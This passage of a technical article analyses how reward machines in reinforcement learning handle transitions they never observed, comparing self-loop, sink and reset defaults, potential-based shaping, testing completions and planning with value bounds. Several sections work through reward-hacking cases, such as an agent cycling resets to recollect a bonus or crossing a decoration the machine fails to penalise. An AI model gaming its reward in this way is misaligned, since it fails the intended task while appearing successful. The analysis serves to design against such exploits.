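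*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) presents a method that learns a reward machine by making queries. The method assumes that the learner can reset the environment and the agent's state, which the paper notes isn't always feasible. Resetting lets each query start from the same place, but it doesn't determine where a missing transition leads.

The difference also affects what the agent can gain from a reset. In Q-learning, the target value for the last step of an episode is that step's reward alone, so if a reset ends the episode, later rewards don't count towards the value of triggering it. If only the machine resets, the episode continues and all later rewards count, so the agent may have a reason to trigger the reset on purpose.

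### Where designers use resets

The clearest use of a reset comes from network security. In *State Frequency Estimation for Anomaly Detection*, Cao, Panichella and colleagues (2024) learn a state machine from normal network traffic and raise an alarm when new traffic visits some state more often than expected. By default, their software, FlexFringe, stops replaying a trace when the current state has no transition for the next event. They configure it to return to the root state and continue with the remaining events, so that they can count state visits over the whole trace. Their detector scored 0.978, 0.874 and 0.933 on three datasets, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It beat every method they compared it with, but those comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reset.

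Going back to the root makes sense there because Cao and colleagues cut the traffic into overlapping windows of ten events, so a trace can begin at any point in an exchange between two computers. The root therefore means "nothing known about earlier events", which is a fair description after an unfamiliar event. In the coffee machine, however, u0 means "no coffee yet", which may be false after a reset.

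Two other learned predictors handle the same problem in ways that resemble a reset:

- *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) sends some transitions it has not yet observed to state 0. The reason is a tie-break: every possible target fits the data equally well, so the algorithm takes the one with the smallest number.
- *An Interdisciplinary Comparison of Sequence Modeling Methods for Next-Element Prediction* (2018) includes an automaton whose state depends only on the last few events. If those events match no known state, it predicts the next event from overall frequencies in the training data. It can recover once the unfamiliar event is no longer among the last few, without returning to a start state.

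Sequence detectors, which watch a stream of inputs for a fixed pattern, also start again after a mismatch, but a good one doesn't always return to the beginning. If the pattern is 1-2-3 and the detector reads two 1s in a row, the second may be the start of the pattern, so the detector should stay in the state for "1 seen". The coffee machine does the same if we reset it and then read the current label again from u0. A second cup then leads back to u1, which is correct, and the reset default gets two of the five open pairs right instead of one.

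Reward machines for repeating tasks also return to an earlier state, but they do so because the task itself loops. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah-like robot to run back and forth between two points, with a reward of 1,000 for each lap. The designers wrote the loop into the machine by hand and gave it no terminal states. The best-performing agents completed nine laps on average within the limit of 1,000 steps.

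No known reward machine learner uses a reset as its general default. A solver that fills unobserved entries arbitrarily can still assign u0 to some of them, so a learned machine may contain unintended resets.

### Losing the coffee and fetching more

The reset and self-loop defaults differ only in u1, where any of the three unseen events makes a machine with the reset default lose its record that the agent has coffee.

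Suppose an agent carrying coffee slips into the mail room, which is four steps from both the coffee machine and the office. A clean route from the coffee machine to the office takes eight steps. Delivering the coffee gives a reward of 1, fetching it gives none, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Default | What the agent has to do next | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Self-loop | Walk 4 steps to the office | 0.9^3 ≈ 0.729 |
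| Reset | Walk 4 steps back for coffee, then 8 to the office | 0.9^11 ≈ 0.314 |
| Sink | Nothing helps | 0 |

Under the reset default, an agent carrying coffee avoids the mail room, although mail is harmless in the true task, but it can recover if it ends up there by accident. It can also recover from false readings by noisy detectors. At the earlier rate of one false reading per 100 steps, a 100-step trip from the coffee machine to the office succeeds about 37% of the time. The agent can try again after each reset, so it needs 2.7 trips on average. Under the sink default, it can't recover from even one false reading.

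The agent can't always recover from a reset. If the only route from the coffee machine to the office passes through the mail room, the machine resets on every trip and no policy can deliver the coffee, just as under the sink default. If there were a second coffee machine on the far side, the agent could walk through the mail room in u0, where mail changes nothing, and then get coffee from that machine. Under the sink default, this route would also fail, because the first mail event would send the reward machine to the sink.

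The reset deters the agent from breaking decorations only while it has coffee. If it then took the four-step shortcut over a decoration, it would arrive at the office in u0 and earn nothing, so it takes the eight-step route that avoids decorations, worth 0.478. On the way to the coffee machine, it has no progress to lose. If the route over a decoration takes three steps and the route around it takes five, followed by eight steps to the office, the agent compares 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349 with 0.9^12 ≈ 0.282 and breaks the decoration, which would end the true task in failure.

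### Collecting the same bonus again

Suppose again that the machine gives a bonus of 0.3 on the pair (u0, c). The agent can collect it only once under the self-loop default. Under the reset default, a visit to the mail room returns the machine to u0, so the agent earns another 0.3 the next time it gets coffee.

If the mail room is two steps from the coffee machine, a round trip takes four steps. Counted from the first coffee, repeating it forever is worth

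0.3 + 0.9^4 · 0.3 + 0.9^8 · 0.3 + ... = 0.3/(1 − 0.9^4) ≈ 0.872.

Delivering the coffee eight steps after fetching it is still worth 0.730. The agent therefore triggers the reset on purpose, walks between the two rooms and never goes to the office.

Whether repeating the cycle is worth more than delivering depends on the distances, the bonus and the discount factor. If the office is at most five steps away, delivery is better. If a round takes six steps, repeating it is worth 0.640, and the agent delivers. With the original distances, the cycle is worth more for any bonus above 0.9^4 · (1 − 0.9^4), or about 0.226. A discount factor closer to 1 makes the problem much worse, because the agent collects the bonus every round but is rewarded for delivery only once. At 0.99, the cycle is worth 7.61 and delivery 1.22.

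The agent doesn't need the mail room to repeat the bonus. The pair (u1, c) is also unobserved, so a second reading of the coffee label resets the machine and a third gives the bonus again. The agent can complete a round in four steps by stepping off the coffee tile and back on twice. If the tile has a wall beside it, the agent can complete a round in two steps by walking into the wall twice. Repeating this shorter round is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9^2), or 1.579. LRM's constraint for compressed traces would prevent the cycle on the coffee tile, but not the one through the mail room.

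Such a cycle is possible only if the machine gives a reward before the task is complete and there is a way back to the state that gives it. The lap-running robot's machine meets both conditions by design. *FORM* and *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* reward only success, which rules out the first condition, so a reset could delay their agents but never earn them any reward.

*ARM-FM* (2025), which uses large pretrained models to write reward machines, deliberately creates the first condition. Its instructions for reviewing a candidate machine call for positive rewards on transitions that signify progress. They also require each state to have an "else" edge back to itself for irrelevant events, so the fallback never returns the machine to an earlier state. If that edge were replaced with a reset, safety would depend on another instruction, to check that the rewards aren't large enough to exploit.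 That is hard to judge from the machine alone, because the threshold of 0.226 comes from the floor plan.

### Bonuses that cancel around a cycle

A designer can encourage progress without creating this cycle by using potential-based reward shaping, which adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward for each move. Toro Icarte and colleagues credit Ng and colleagues (1999) with proving that this addition doesn't change which policies are optimal.

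The reason is a cancellation. Over T steps that take the machine from u_0 to u_T, where the subscripts count time steps, the discounted sum of the payments is

Σ γ^t · [γΦ(u_{t+1}) − Φ(u_t)] = γ^T · Φ(u_T) − Φ(u_0), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

Step t adds γ^(t+1) · Φ(u_{t+1}) and step t + 1 subtracts it, so only the first and last terms of the sum remain. If the machine starts in a state u and is back in u after T steps, the sum is (γ^T − 1) · Φ(u). The agent would receive the same sum if the machine stayed in u for all T steps, so it earns no more from shaping by going round a cycle than by waiting.

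Shaping also doesn't affect the choice between cycling and finishing. An agent's total from shaping is −Φ(u_0) whether it cycles forever, which shrinks γ^T to 0, or finishes in a terminal state with a potential of 0.

We can turn the coffee bonus into a shaping reward by setting Φ(u0) = 0, Φ(u1) = 1/3 and the potential of the terminal states to 0. Fetching coffee then adds 0.9 · 1/3 = 0.3 to the reward, as before. Each step the agent takes with coffee subtracts 0.033, and returning to u0 subtracts 0.333. The table shows one round through the mail room, then compares endless rounds with a delivery.

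| Step | Event | Machine | Plain bonus | Shaping on every move | Shaping, but 0 on the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coffee | u0 → u1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | None | u1 → u1 | 0 | −0.033 | −0.033 |
| 2 | Mail | u1 → u0 | 0 | −0.333 | 0 |
| 3 | None | u0 → u0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | One round, discounted | | 0.300 | 0 | 0.270 |
| | Rounds forever | | 0.872 | 0 | 0.785 |
| | Delivery after 8 steps | | 0.730 | 0.430 | 0.430 |

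With shaping on every move, the cycle has value 0 and delivery has value 0.9^8, the same as with no bonus. If the default transition gives a reward of 0 instead of its shaping term, the agent keeps the bonus even after it loses the coffee. The cycle's value then exceeds delivery's by even more than it does with the plain bonus.

The shaping reward for a reset doesn't have to be negative. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' coffee example, the potentials are −0.9 before coffee and −1 after it. If we added a reset from the second state to the first, it would give 0.9 · (−0.9) + 1 = 0.19, which seems to reward the agent for losing the coffee. But fetching the coffee gives 0, and the discounted total for a four-step loop from the first state back to itself is 0.310, the same as for standing still there for four steps.

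Shaping can't remove the advantage of a cycle that the ordinary rewards already create. If a designer keeps the plain bonus of 0.3 and adds shaping, every policy gains the same total from shaping, so the cycle is still worth 0.142 more than delivery. The automated method of Toro Icarte and colleagues would include the cycle in its potentials, because it calculates the value of each machine state as if the agent could produce any label in a single step. With a plain bonus and a reset default, it would value u1 at 1.42, for resetting and fetching more coffee, rather than at 1, for delivering.

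If the designer completes the machine before computing the shaping reward for every transition, the default transitions therefore get the right shaping reward automatically. A program that adds shaping only to the listed transitions, and sends every other event to u0 with a reward of 0, produces the values in the last column of the table. LRM's estimate of 0 for unvisited pairs produces the same values if the recorded rewards already include the shaping rewards.

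## How does the default enter training, and can experience correct it?

So far we have assumed that the machine is finished before the agent trains on it. Many methods instead alternate between training the agent and relearning the machine from the agent's traces, so each new machine changes what the agent does next. Training can therefore reveal a wrong default, but only if the agent encounters an event that the default handles incorrectly, and the default itself affects whether the agent does.

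### One visit updates every machine state

Q-learning for reward machines keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in environment state s while the machine is in state u. Parać and colleagues give the update after a step to s′, which amounts to

q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α · [r + γ · max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a)].

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards its target, r + γ · max q(s′, u′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. The agent's step supplies s, a and s′, while the machine supplies the reward r and the next state u′. The learner can therefore repeat the update for every machine state u, including those the machine was not in.

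Suppose an agent without coffee steps from a corridor into the mail room. The real step uses the entry for (u0, m), but the algorithm also calculates what the step would have been worth in u1, which requires the entry for (u1, m). Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. With the distances from the previous section, being in the mail room is worth 0.729 in u1 and 0.314 in u0. The estimate for entering the room with coffee still has its initial value of 0.4.

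| Entry for (u1, m) | Target | Estimate after one visit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-loop | 0.9 · 0.729 ≈ 0.656 | 0.528 |
| Reset | 0.9 · 0.314 ≈ 0.282 | 0.341 |
| Sink | 0 | 0.200 |
| Acceptance with a reward of 1 (solver-chosen) | 1 | 0.700 |

After ten such visits, each estimate is within 0.001 of its target. If a route around the mail room is worth 0.478 from the same corridor tile, an agent with coffee will walk through the room under the self-loop default and around it under the other two defaults. With the solver-chosen entry, it will enter the room to collect a reward that appears in no trace. The agent has never carried coffee into the mail room in any of the four cases. The value of 0.729 doesn't have to come from a real delivery either, because every walk from the mail room to the office without coffee also updates u1.

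If the environment ends the episode when a decoration breaks, the policy can be right even while (u1, d) remains a self-loop. The agent collects nothing after the break, whatever the machine's entry is, and a learner that applies the ending to every machine state sets all the targets to the immediate reward. One decoration broken without coffee then also teaches the agent to avoid decorations when it has coffee. But applying every ending to every state would be wrong for deliveries, because reaching the office ends the episode in u1 and not in u0. An agent without coffee would learn to avoid the office tile even when the shortest way to the coffee machine crosses it. The pseudocode for LRM passes the end-of-episode signal to the policy update, but Toro Icarte and colleagues don't specify which machine states it applies to.

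The 2026 version of Prob-IRM trains its policy with PPO instead of replaying steps in this way. PPO is a standard algorithm that updates a neural network from the episodes the agent has just completed. Parac and colleagues feed the network the agent's actual belief over machine states, so an unobserved transition affects training only when the agent's own path, or a noisy reading along it, gives that transition some weight.

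### LRM's filter

Toro Icarte and colleagues noticed a different problem with replaying steps. In a partially observable world, a step that was possible in one machine state may be impossible in another. In their cookie world, one machine state means that the cookie is in the blue room. The agent can't find a cookie in the green room in that state, so training the state's policy on a step where it does would distort the policy.

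Their solution uses the sets N(u, σ) from LRM's objective, which contain the labels that followed σ in machine state u. When the agent steps from label σ to σ′, the learner updates the policy for u only if σ′ is in N(u, σ).

The filter also keeps unobserved transitions out of the replayed steps. A label enters N(u, σ) only if it occurs in some trace while the machine is in u, and that trace then exercises that pair of state and label. In the two coffee traces, the office is the only label that follows an empty label in u1. The step from the corridor into the mail room therefore does not change the estimates for u1, and none of the changes in the table above occur.

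The estimate for entering the mail room with coffee then stays at its initial value, which acts as another default. If that value is 0.4, the agent prefers the clean route, which is worth 0.478, but at 0.6 it would prefer the mail room. If a neural network supplies the estimates, the value depends on how the network generalises from other inputs. The filter also doesn't change the machine. When an agent with coffee enters the mail room, the machine still moves to the state given by its entry for (u1, m), and the agent chooses its next action based on that state.

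Toro Icarte and colleagues describe another weakness of the filter, which can exclude events that never happened in a state but can't correct for how often events happen. In their example, a hidden force pushes the agent downwards, and a button switches the force off. The same labels are possible either way, so the filter lets every step through. Steps recorded with the force on then train the policy for when it is off, although the same action has different effects.

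Their experiments suggest how much a faulty machine matters when a learner replays steps. They trained two kinds of agent in three partially observable grid worlds, with 30 runs in each. LRM+DDQN uses the machine only as a memory and learns from the environment's rewards. LRM+DQRM keeps a separate policy for each machine state and trains it on filtered replays and the machine's estimated rewards. LRM+DQRM learned faster and reached considerably better policies in a world with two keys and two locked doors. But it was less stable than LRM+DDQN when tabu search had produced the machine.

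Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest that tabu search found worse machines and that a machine's faults do more harm to agents that rely more on its structure. In their separate comparison on 120 learning problems, tabu search found the best solution of any method 28 times, while local search did so 85 times. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of wrong defaults from those of other faults in the machine.

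### What prompts a learner to revise its machine

A learner can check its machine against new experience as long as the environment still returns something the machine is supposed to predict. Methods differ in what they compare.

When the agent reads an unfamiliar label, meaning a σ′ after σ in state u that is not in N(u, σ), LRM adds the current trace to its data and searches for a machine again. It keeps the old machine unless the new one has a lower cost. If it switches, it discards the policy and trains a new one from scratch.

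In ISA, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues run the machine learner only when the current machine misclassifies a trace. This happens when a goal trace doesn't end in the accepting state, a dead-end trace doesn't end in the rejecting state, or an incomplete trace ends in either. JIRP uses counterexamples similarly but identifies them by comparing rewards.

Suppose an agent with coffee reaches the mail room or breaks a decoration for the first time. As before, mail is harmless and a broken decoration is a dead end. The table shows where a machine with each default would end up and whether ISA's test would detect an error.

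| Trace | True outcome | Self-loop | Sink | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty, c, m) | Incomplete | u1, no mismatch | Rejecting, mismatch | u0, no mismatch |
| (empty, c, m, o) | Goal | Accepting, no mismatch | Rejecting, mismatch | u0, mismatch |
| (empty, c, d) | Dead end | u1, mismatch | Rejecting, no mismatch | u0, mismatch |

In the first row, the reset machine is in the wrong state, but the test doesn't detect this because u0 and u1 are both non-terminal. The error shows only if the agent goes on to the office. LRM's test would start a new search in all three rows, even if the machine's entry were already correct, because neither mail nor a decoration has followed coffee in u1 before.

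LRM's test ignores rewards, so it also misses errors that ISA's would catch. Suppose that mail does spill the coffee and the machine wrongly stays in u1. The agent walks from the mail room across bare floor to the office and gets no reward. Its visit to the mail room triggers a search, but the failed delivery doesn't, since the office has followed an empty label in u1 before. Even if the failed delivery enters the data for some other reason, nothing in the search objective directly favors separating it from the successful one. LRM would then average the two rewards and estimate the reward for (u1, o) at about 0.5.

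#### Averaging errors under noise

With noisy detectors, a single misclassified trace may only mean that a sensor was wrong, so Prob-IRM measures how badly the machine predicted each episode's outcome. It divides the agent's final belief into three parts, for the accepting state, the rejecting state and all other states. The error is −log p, where p is the probability the machine gave the true outcome. Prob-IRM learns a new machine when the average error since the last revision exceeds a threshold, which Parac and colleagues set at 0.6. This corresponds to a typical p of about 0.55.

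Two further rules limit unnecessary revisions. A minimum number of episodes must pass between revisions, and a new machine replaces the old one only if it scores better. When Parac and colleagues varied the threshold from 0 to 2 on the CoffeeMail task, performance changed little, and they attribute this to the score comparison.

However, averaging could hide a rare error. Suppose the machine gives failure a probability of 0.01 whenever the agent breaks a decoration, and predicts all other episodes perfectly. Each broken decoration then contributes an error of 4.6, so decorations would have to break in more than 13% of episodes to push the average above 0.6. If the machine has no path to the rejecting state, p is 0 and the error is infinite, so a single broken decoration would push the average above 0.6 unless the program caps the error.

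Prob-IRM trains its policy on rewards from the learned reward machine rather than from the environment, so its only outside check is the report of how each episode ended. Parac and colleagues suggest that a supervisor, such as a person, could provide this report.

### When the machine is the only judge

These outcome tests stop working if the learned machine is the agent's only source of information about success. This can happen when someone learns a machine from a fixed set of traces or from an expert's behaviour, as Shehab and colleagues do, and then uses it to train an agent in a simulator that models movement but not the task. The simulator doesn't end the episode when a decoration breaks, and no one checks the result. The agent trained on the self-loop machine then takes the shortcut over the decoration every time. Training looks successful because the machine registers a delivery in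 every episode.

If an overly strict machine rejects the only route to the office, the agent's return stays at 0. That can be a sign that the machine is wrong, although the fault could also lie in the simulator or the training algorithm. If the machine accepts a longer route, the agent can earn reward by taking it, and this sign disappears.

LRM's test for unfamiliar labels would still work in this setting, since it doesn't use rewards. It could detect when the agent first reaches a decoration with coffee. But further episodes in the simulator can't show whether the machine should have rejected, so a person or another source of data has to supply the answer.

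### Some errors attract the agent and others keep it away

If the environment does report outcomes, whether the agent finds an error depends largely on whether the machine overvalues or undervalues the event. The agent seeks high returns, so it tends to test overvalued entries and avoid undervalued ones.

| True effect | Default | What the agent does | Resulting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decoration breaks and ends the task | Self-loop | Treats decorations as floor until one ends an episode | A dead-end trace that the machine doesn't reject |
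| Mail spills the coffee | Self-loop | Walks through the mail room if it is on the way | A machine that accepts although no delivery took place |
| The mail room also serves coffee | Self-loop | Walks on to the coffee machine | None, because (m, c, o) fits |
| Mail is harmless | Sink | Stays out of the mail room | None without exploration |
| Mail is harmless | Reset | Stays out, or fetches more coffee after a slip | None, because (c, m, c, o) fits |

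In the first two rows, the agent corrects the machine by making the mistake. The mistake breaks a decoration or wastes a trip, and training a new policy takes time. This is less of a problem for an agent in a simulator than for a physical robot.

The sink default produces the opposite pattern. One visit to the mail room with coffee would expose the error, because the machine would reject while the episode continued. But training on replayed steps can steer the agent away before it has ever carried coffee there, and it then discovers the error only if random actions take it into the room. LRM's agents choose a random action 10% of the time, so with four possible moves, any particular unwanted move has a 2.5% chance per step. An agent that passes the mail room door once per episode enters by chance about once in 40 episodes. If the room is three moves off its route, all three have to be random,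 because the policy leads the agent back after each one, and the chance drops to about 1 in 64,000 per attempt.

The incomplete trace (empty, c, m) rules out the rejecting state, but it doesn't show whether mail keeps the machine in u1 or returns it to u0.

The reset default's error can go unnoticed even when the agent visits the mail room. The visit returns the machine to u0, so the trained agent fetches a second cup and delivers it. The environment signals success and the machine accepts, so there is no mismatch. A mismatch would appear only if the agent walked straight from the mail room to the office, which the machine does not reward.

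The third row of the table shows that self-loops have the same weakness. The error slows the agent in every episode, but its successful episodes don't reveal it.

Early exploration reduces the problem, since an untrained agent doesn't yet avoid anything. Toro Icarte and colleagues collect 200,000 steps with a random policy before they learn the first machine. Prob-IRM begins with a machine that stays in its initial state on every label, so the machine gives no reward that could steer the agent. In the Coffee task, Parac and colleagues found that learning the machine once was enough at every noise level, and they credit the larger number of traces collected beforehand. Toro Icarte and colleagues also cite work by Gaon and Brafman and by Xu and colleagues that can sometimes direct exploration towards errors in the machine. They leave its use in partially observable worlds to future research.

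Exploration can't reveal an error in a reward machine if the environment never produces a trace that contradicts it. Parac and colleagues imagine an office that the agent can reach only after visiting the coffee machine. A learner that prefers small reward machines would reward arrival at the office and leave out coffee, because that smaller machine fits every trace. The rewards would be correct until another door let the agent reach the office without visiting the coffee machine.

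### Traces generated from the machine itself

Prob-IRM can lose a correction. Unlike ISA, it may leave examples unexplained to keep the program short, so an event it has already learned about can return to the self-loop default.

Parac and colleagues construct a case in which the agent succeeds by reaching either A or B. The goal examples share a total penalty of 10, and each edge adds 6 to the program's length. After one visit to A, the learner adds an edge for A. After two visits to B, the penalties are about 3 for A and 7 for B. A machine with only the B edge then scores about 9 (6 for the edge plus 3 for A), compared with 13 for only the A edge and 12 for both. The learner therefore switches to B, and A becomes a self-loop. Further visits to A reverse the choice, and the learner keeps switching indefinitely.

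They consider this unlikely in practice, because each switch needs more new evidence than the last. The tenth machine requires seven additional traces, and the hundredth requires about 500 million.

In the 2026 version of Prob-IRM, Parac and colleagues added extra traces generated from the machine in use. These traces help preserve earlier knowledge when the real traces behind it become rare. But they are subsequences of the machine's guards, and the machine itself classifies them, so its default for an unobserved transition can become training data.

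Suppose the agent has broken a decoration only while carrying coffee. The machine has an edge to the rejecting state from u1 but none from u0. Its two paths are (c, o) and (c, d), which produce five traces:

| Generated trace | The machine's classification | True outcome |
|---|---|---|
| (c, o) | Goal | Goal |
| (c) | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| (o) | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| (c, d) | Dead end | Dead end |
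| (d) | Incomplete | Dead end |

The last trace is wrong. When an agent breaks a decoration, the machine stays in u0 only because it has no edge for that case, but the training set now contains an example in which the task continues.

The feedback doesn't turn every gap into a false example. Mail never appears in the generated traces because no guard includes it. If the agent had broken a decoration only when it had no coffee, the paths would be (c, o) and (d). Neither would contain both coffee and a decoration, so the gap at (u1, d) would remain.

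Suppose the agent later breaks a decoration without coffee. The real trace (d) is a dead end and contradicts the generated one, so the learner can fit only one of them. Prob-IRM draws ten samples from each real trace, gives each generated trace a quarter of the weight of a real sample, and divides these weights by the number of examples of the same type. If there are 100 dead-end examples and 10,000 incomplete ones, the real trace has a weight of 10/100 = 0.1 and one generated copy has a weight of 0.25/10,000 = 0.000025, so it would take 4,000 copies to match the real trace. Read literally, the pseudocode adds the generated traces again after every episode, so a machine that stays in use for thousands of episodes could accumulate that many. The learner would probably fit the real trace if it arrived early, but would be less likely to do so after a long period without broken decorations.

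Parac and colleagues tested the generated traces on the task of touching a red, a green, a blue and a cyan ball in order, with detectors whose positive readings were correct 80% of the time. They compared a weight of 0.25 with a weight of 0, which discards the generated traces. Convergence was substantially faster with the traces included, although the published text gives no figure. They had chosen 0.25 through a search on the Coffee task, where it was the lowest of the four non-zero weights they tried.

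This ablation suggests that generated traces speed up learning, but it doesn't test whether they preserve wrong defaults. The task description mentions no penalty for touching a ball out of order, so the self-loops that the generated traces reinforce are presumably correct. Testing the feedback problem would require a task in which an event is harmless in one machine state and fatal in another, and an agent that first encounters the event in the state where it is harmless.

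## Can the gaps be left open, and which of them matter?

A default commits the machine to one answer for every gap. The alternative is to mark the missing entry "unknown" and plan with several possible targets at once. *Testing and Active Learning of Resettable Finite-State Machines* (Soucha, 2019) allows for such gaps by defining each machine with a list of the state-input pairs that have a transition and leaving its behaviour on every other pair undefined. This definition is enough to describe a machine, but not to choose an agent's next action.

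### Self-loops and chaos in software testing

Software testers have long faced the same problem. The specification they test a program against is often a state machine that covers only some of the inputs in each state, but the program has to react to all of them. Under a common rule called ioco, a program passes if it gives only permitted outputs after every sequence of events in the specification, so testers usually allow the program to do anything after an input that the specification leaves out.

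*Compositional Testing with IOCO*, by van der Bijl, Rensink and Tretmans, describes two ways to fill in such a specification. In angelic completion, the machine discards unspecified inputs through self-loops, which is the self-loop default. In demonic completion, a term the paper takes from De Nicola and Segala, an unspecified input leads to a chaos state that the machine never leaves and in which every output is correct, including no output.

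Nothing a program does in the chaos state can count as a mistake. This is the opposite of a rejecting sink, where nothing the agent does can succeed, but the two states look alike and the vocabulary makes them easy to confuse. For example, Luthmann, Mennicke and Lochau (2015), in *Towards an I/O Conformance Testing Theory for Software Product Lines*, define a "chaotic completion" that adds an error state with no outputs, and they credit both this and the angelic version to Vaandrager.

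| Completion | After an unspecified input | Closest default |
|---|---|---|
| Angelic | The machine stays where it is | Self-loop |
| Chaotic (Luthmann and colleagues) | It enters an error state for good and gives no more outputs | Sink |
| Demonic (van der Bijl and colleagues) | Every behaviour is correct from then on | None |

Only the demonic version leaves open what happens on an unobserved transition. *Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing* (2016) also distinguishes demonic completion, which still allows any later refinement of an unspecified input, from angelic completion, which ignores the input.

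Leaving the transition out can cause errors when two machines run together. In an example by van der Bijl and colleagues, a vending machine has one part that handles coins and another that makes drinks. The drinks part may send an error signal, but the coin part's specification has no transition for it. The combined specification therefore omits the error, although the real machine can produce it. As a result, each part passes its own test but the assembled machine fails. A planner that combines a partial reward machine with a model of the office could make the same mistake. Without an entry for (u1, d), the combined model omits the step onto a decoration, so the planner treats it as impossible.

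Demonic completion solves this problem but hides which inputs the specification left unspecified, so testing tools generate many tests that no program can fail. Van der Bijl and colleagues avoid these tests by skipping every sequence that contains an unspecified input. They also plan to flag the added states so that testing can stop there. A learned reward machine could similarly flag each transition it never observed, and anyone reading a log of the agent's behaviour could then see when the agent had relied on a flagged transition.

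Even self-loops are not always a safe way to complete a specification. *Matching Implementations to Specifications* (Janssen and Tretmans, 2019) gives an example of a specification that can silently take either of two branches. One branch produces an output after a certain input, and the other has no transition for that input. Adding a self-loop to the second branch would permit silence after the input, which the first branch rules out, so the completed machine would violate the original specification. This conflict can't arise in an ordinary reward machine, because each trace leads to exactly one state.

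### The lowest and highest value of an action

A reward machine has to output a definite reward, so it can't treat everything as correct. But a planner can calculate the lowest and highest returns that the open entries allow. Let T(u, σ) be the set of allowed targets when the machine reads label σ in state u. The set has one member if the pair (u, σ) was observed. Otherwise, it might contain the current state, the rejecting state and the initial state, which are the targets of the three defaults.

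The usual Bellman equation expresses the value of a situation in terms of the values of the situations that can follow it. The version for the lower value adds a minimum over the allowed targets:

V_low(s, u) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min over u′ in T(u, σ) of [r(u, σ, u′) + γ · V_low(s′, u′)]

The sum runs over the environment states s′ that can follow action a, P gives their probabilities, and σ is the label at s′. Terminal machine states have a value of 0. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the upper value, V_up. Both values take the maximum over the agent's actions.

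Suppose the agent is at the coffee machine with coffee. As before, the office is four steps away by a route with a decoration halfway along it, or eight steps away by a clean route. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Route | Stay | Sink | Reset | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, over the decoration | 0.729 | 0 | 0.314 | 0 | 0.729 |
| 8 steps, clean | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.478 |

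The 0.314 assumes that the agent turns back at the decoration, fetches another coffee and takes the clean route.

A planner that uses lower values takes the clean route. Robust decision processes follow the same logic, but there the uncertainty is in the environment rather than the reward machine. The planner knows only a set of possible environments and maximises the return in the worst of them. Pessimistic methods in offline reinforcement learning, which trains agents on a fixed dataset, similarly penalise actions that the data cover poorly.

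A planner that uses upper values crosses the decoration. Exploration researchers call this optimism. The agent treats an untried option as if it were good, so it either collects a high reward or learns that the option is bad. One broken decoration would narrow T(u1, d) to the rejecting state, and the agent would switch to the clean route.

When all rewards are zero or positive and the sink is an allowed target, taking the minimum gives the same result as the sink default, because the sink is worth 0 and no target is worth less. It therefore has the same weakness when the only route leads through the mail room. The designer can avoid this by narrowing T for particular events, for example by removing the rejecting state from the targets for mail.

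When each step has a penalty, the two rules can lead to different behavior. In the earlier example, with a penalty of 0.1 per step and no discounting, a 12-step delivery returned −0.2. The sink default gave the agent an incentive to fail, because walking into an unseen event ended the episode at −0.1. Suppose the event is one step off the route, which leaves the office 13 steps away. If the machine may either stay in its current state or end the episode there, staying is worth 1 − 1.3 = −0.3 and ending is worth 0. Taking the minimum gives −0.3, and the step into the event lowers that to −0.4. This is worse than −0.2, so the agent delivers the coffee.

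Both values are bounds, and the range between them can be too wide because the equation chooses a target separately each time it evaluates a step. It may combine a sink at one decoration with a reset at another, but a real machine uses the same entry for (u1, d) at every decoration in the office.

### A wide range is not the same as an important gap

In this floor plan, (u1, d) is the gap to ask about, because the agent should take the short route if decorations are harmless and the clean route otherwise. The mail room and a second cup make no difference as long as neither lies on a route that could be shorter than eight steps.

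We can estimate the value of asking whether decorations are harmless by guessing the probability p that they are and assuming that they otherwise end the task. The short route is then worth 0.729p, which exceeds 0.478 only if p is above 0.656. At p = 0.5, the agent earns 0.478 without asking. Asking first would earn it 0.729 half the time and 0.478 the other half, an average of 0.604, so the answer is worth about 0.125 per delivery.

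The size of the range alone can mislead. Suppose the only route to the office leads through the mail room and takes eight steps. Depending on (u1, m), the trip is worth 0.478 or nothing, a wider range than the one the decoration leaves after the agent has allowed for its clean alternative. Yet the agent needs no answer. If mail is harmless, it should go through, and if mail is a failure or a reset, no other route would have earned anything either. Going through is best or tied for best in every case. (With a cost per step, staying put could be better, and the answer would matter again.)

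A gap doesn't matter if every way of filling it gives the same best policy in the situations the agent reaches. This depends on the environment, so a new wall or a slippery floor can make a gap matter that didn't before.

Testing the gaps one at a time can miss combinations. Suppose the short route crosses both the mail room and a decoration, and every gap starts out as a sink. Making only one of these events harmless leaves the route blocked by the other, so the policy doesn't change and both gaps seem irrelevant. But if both events are harmless, the short route is best. Starting with every gap as a self-loop exposes the problem, because turning either of these two into a sink then changes the route. If asking about either event takes the same effort, it makes sense to ask first about the one more likely to be fatal, because one fatal event rules out the route.

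An action can't be best under any completion if its upper value is below another action's lower value. For example, a nine-step route through the mail room has an upper value of 0.9^8, or 0.430, which is below the clean route's lower value of 0.478, so nothing the agent could learn about mail would make it the better route.

These checks lead to a procedure:

1. List every pair of machine state and label that no trace exercises.
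2. Discard the pairs that the environment can't produce. This requires a map or similar knowledge. A pair is safe to discard only if no allowed completion makes it reachable.
3. Solve for the best policy under each default, and calculate the lower and upper values.
4. Compare the policies. Where they part, look for gaps on the routes they take, and rule out actions whose upper values are too low.
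5. For each remaining gap, run an experiment, ask someone who knows the task or set a default for that particular event.

With the three allowed targets, the coffee example has 108 completions. Each of the three gaps in u1 has three possible targets, and each of the two gaps in u0 has two, because staying and resetting are the same there. Step 3 needs only five solutions rather than 108.

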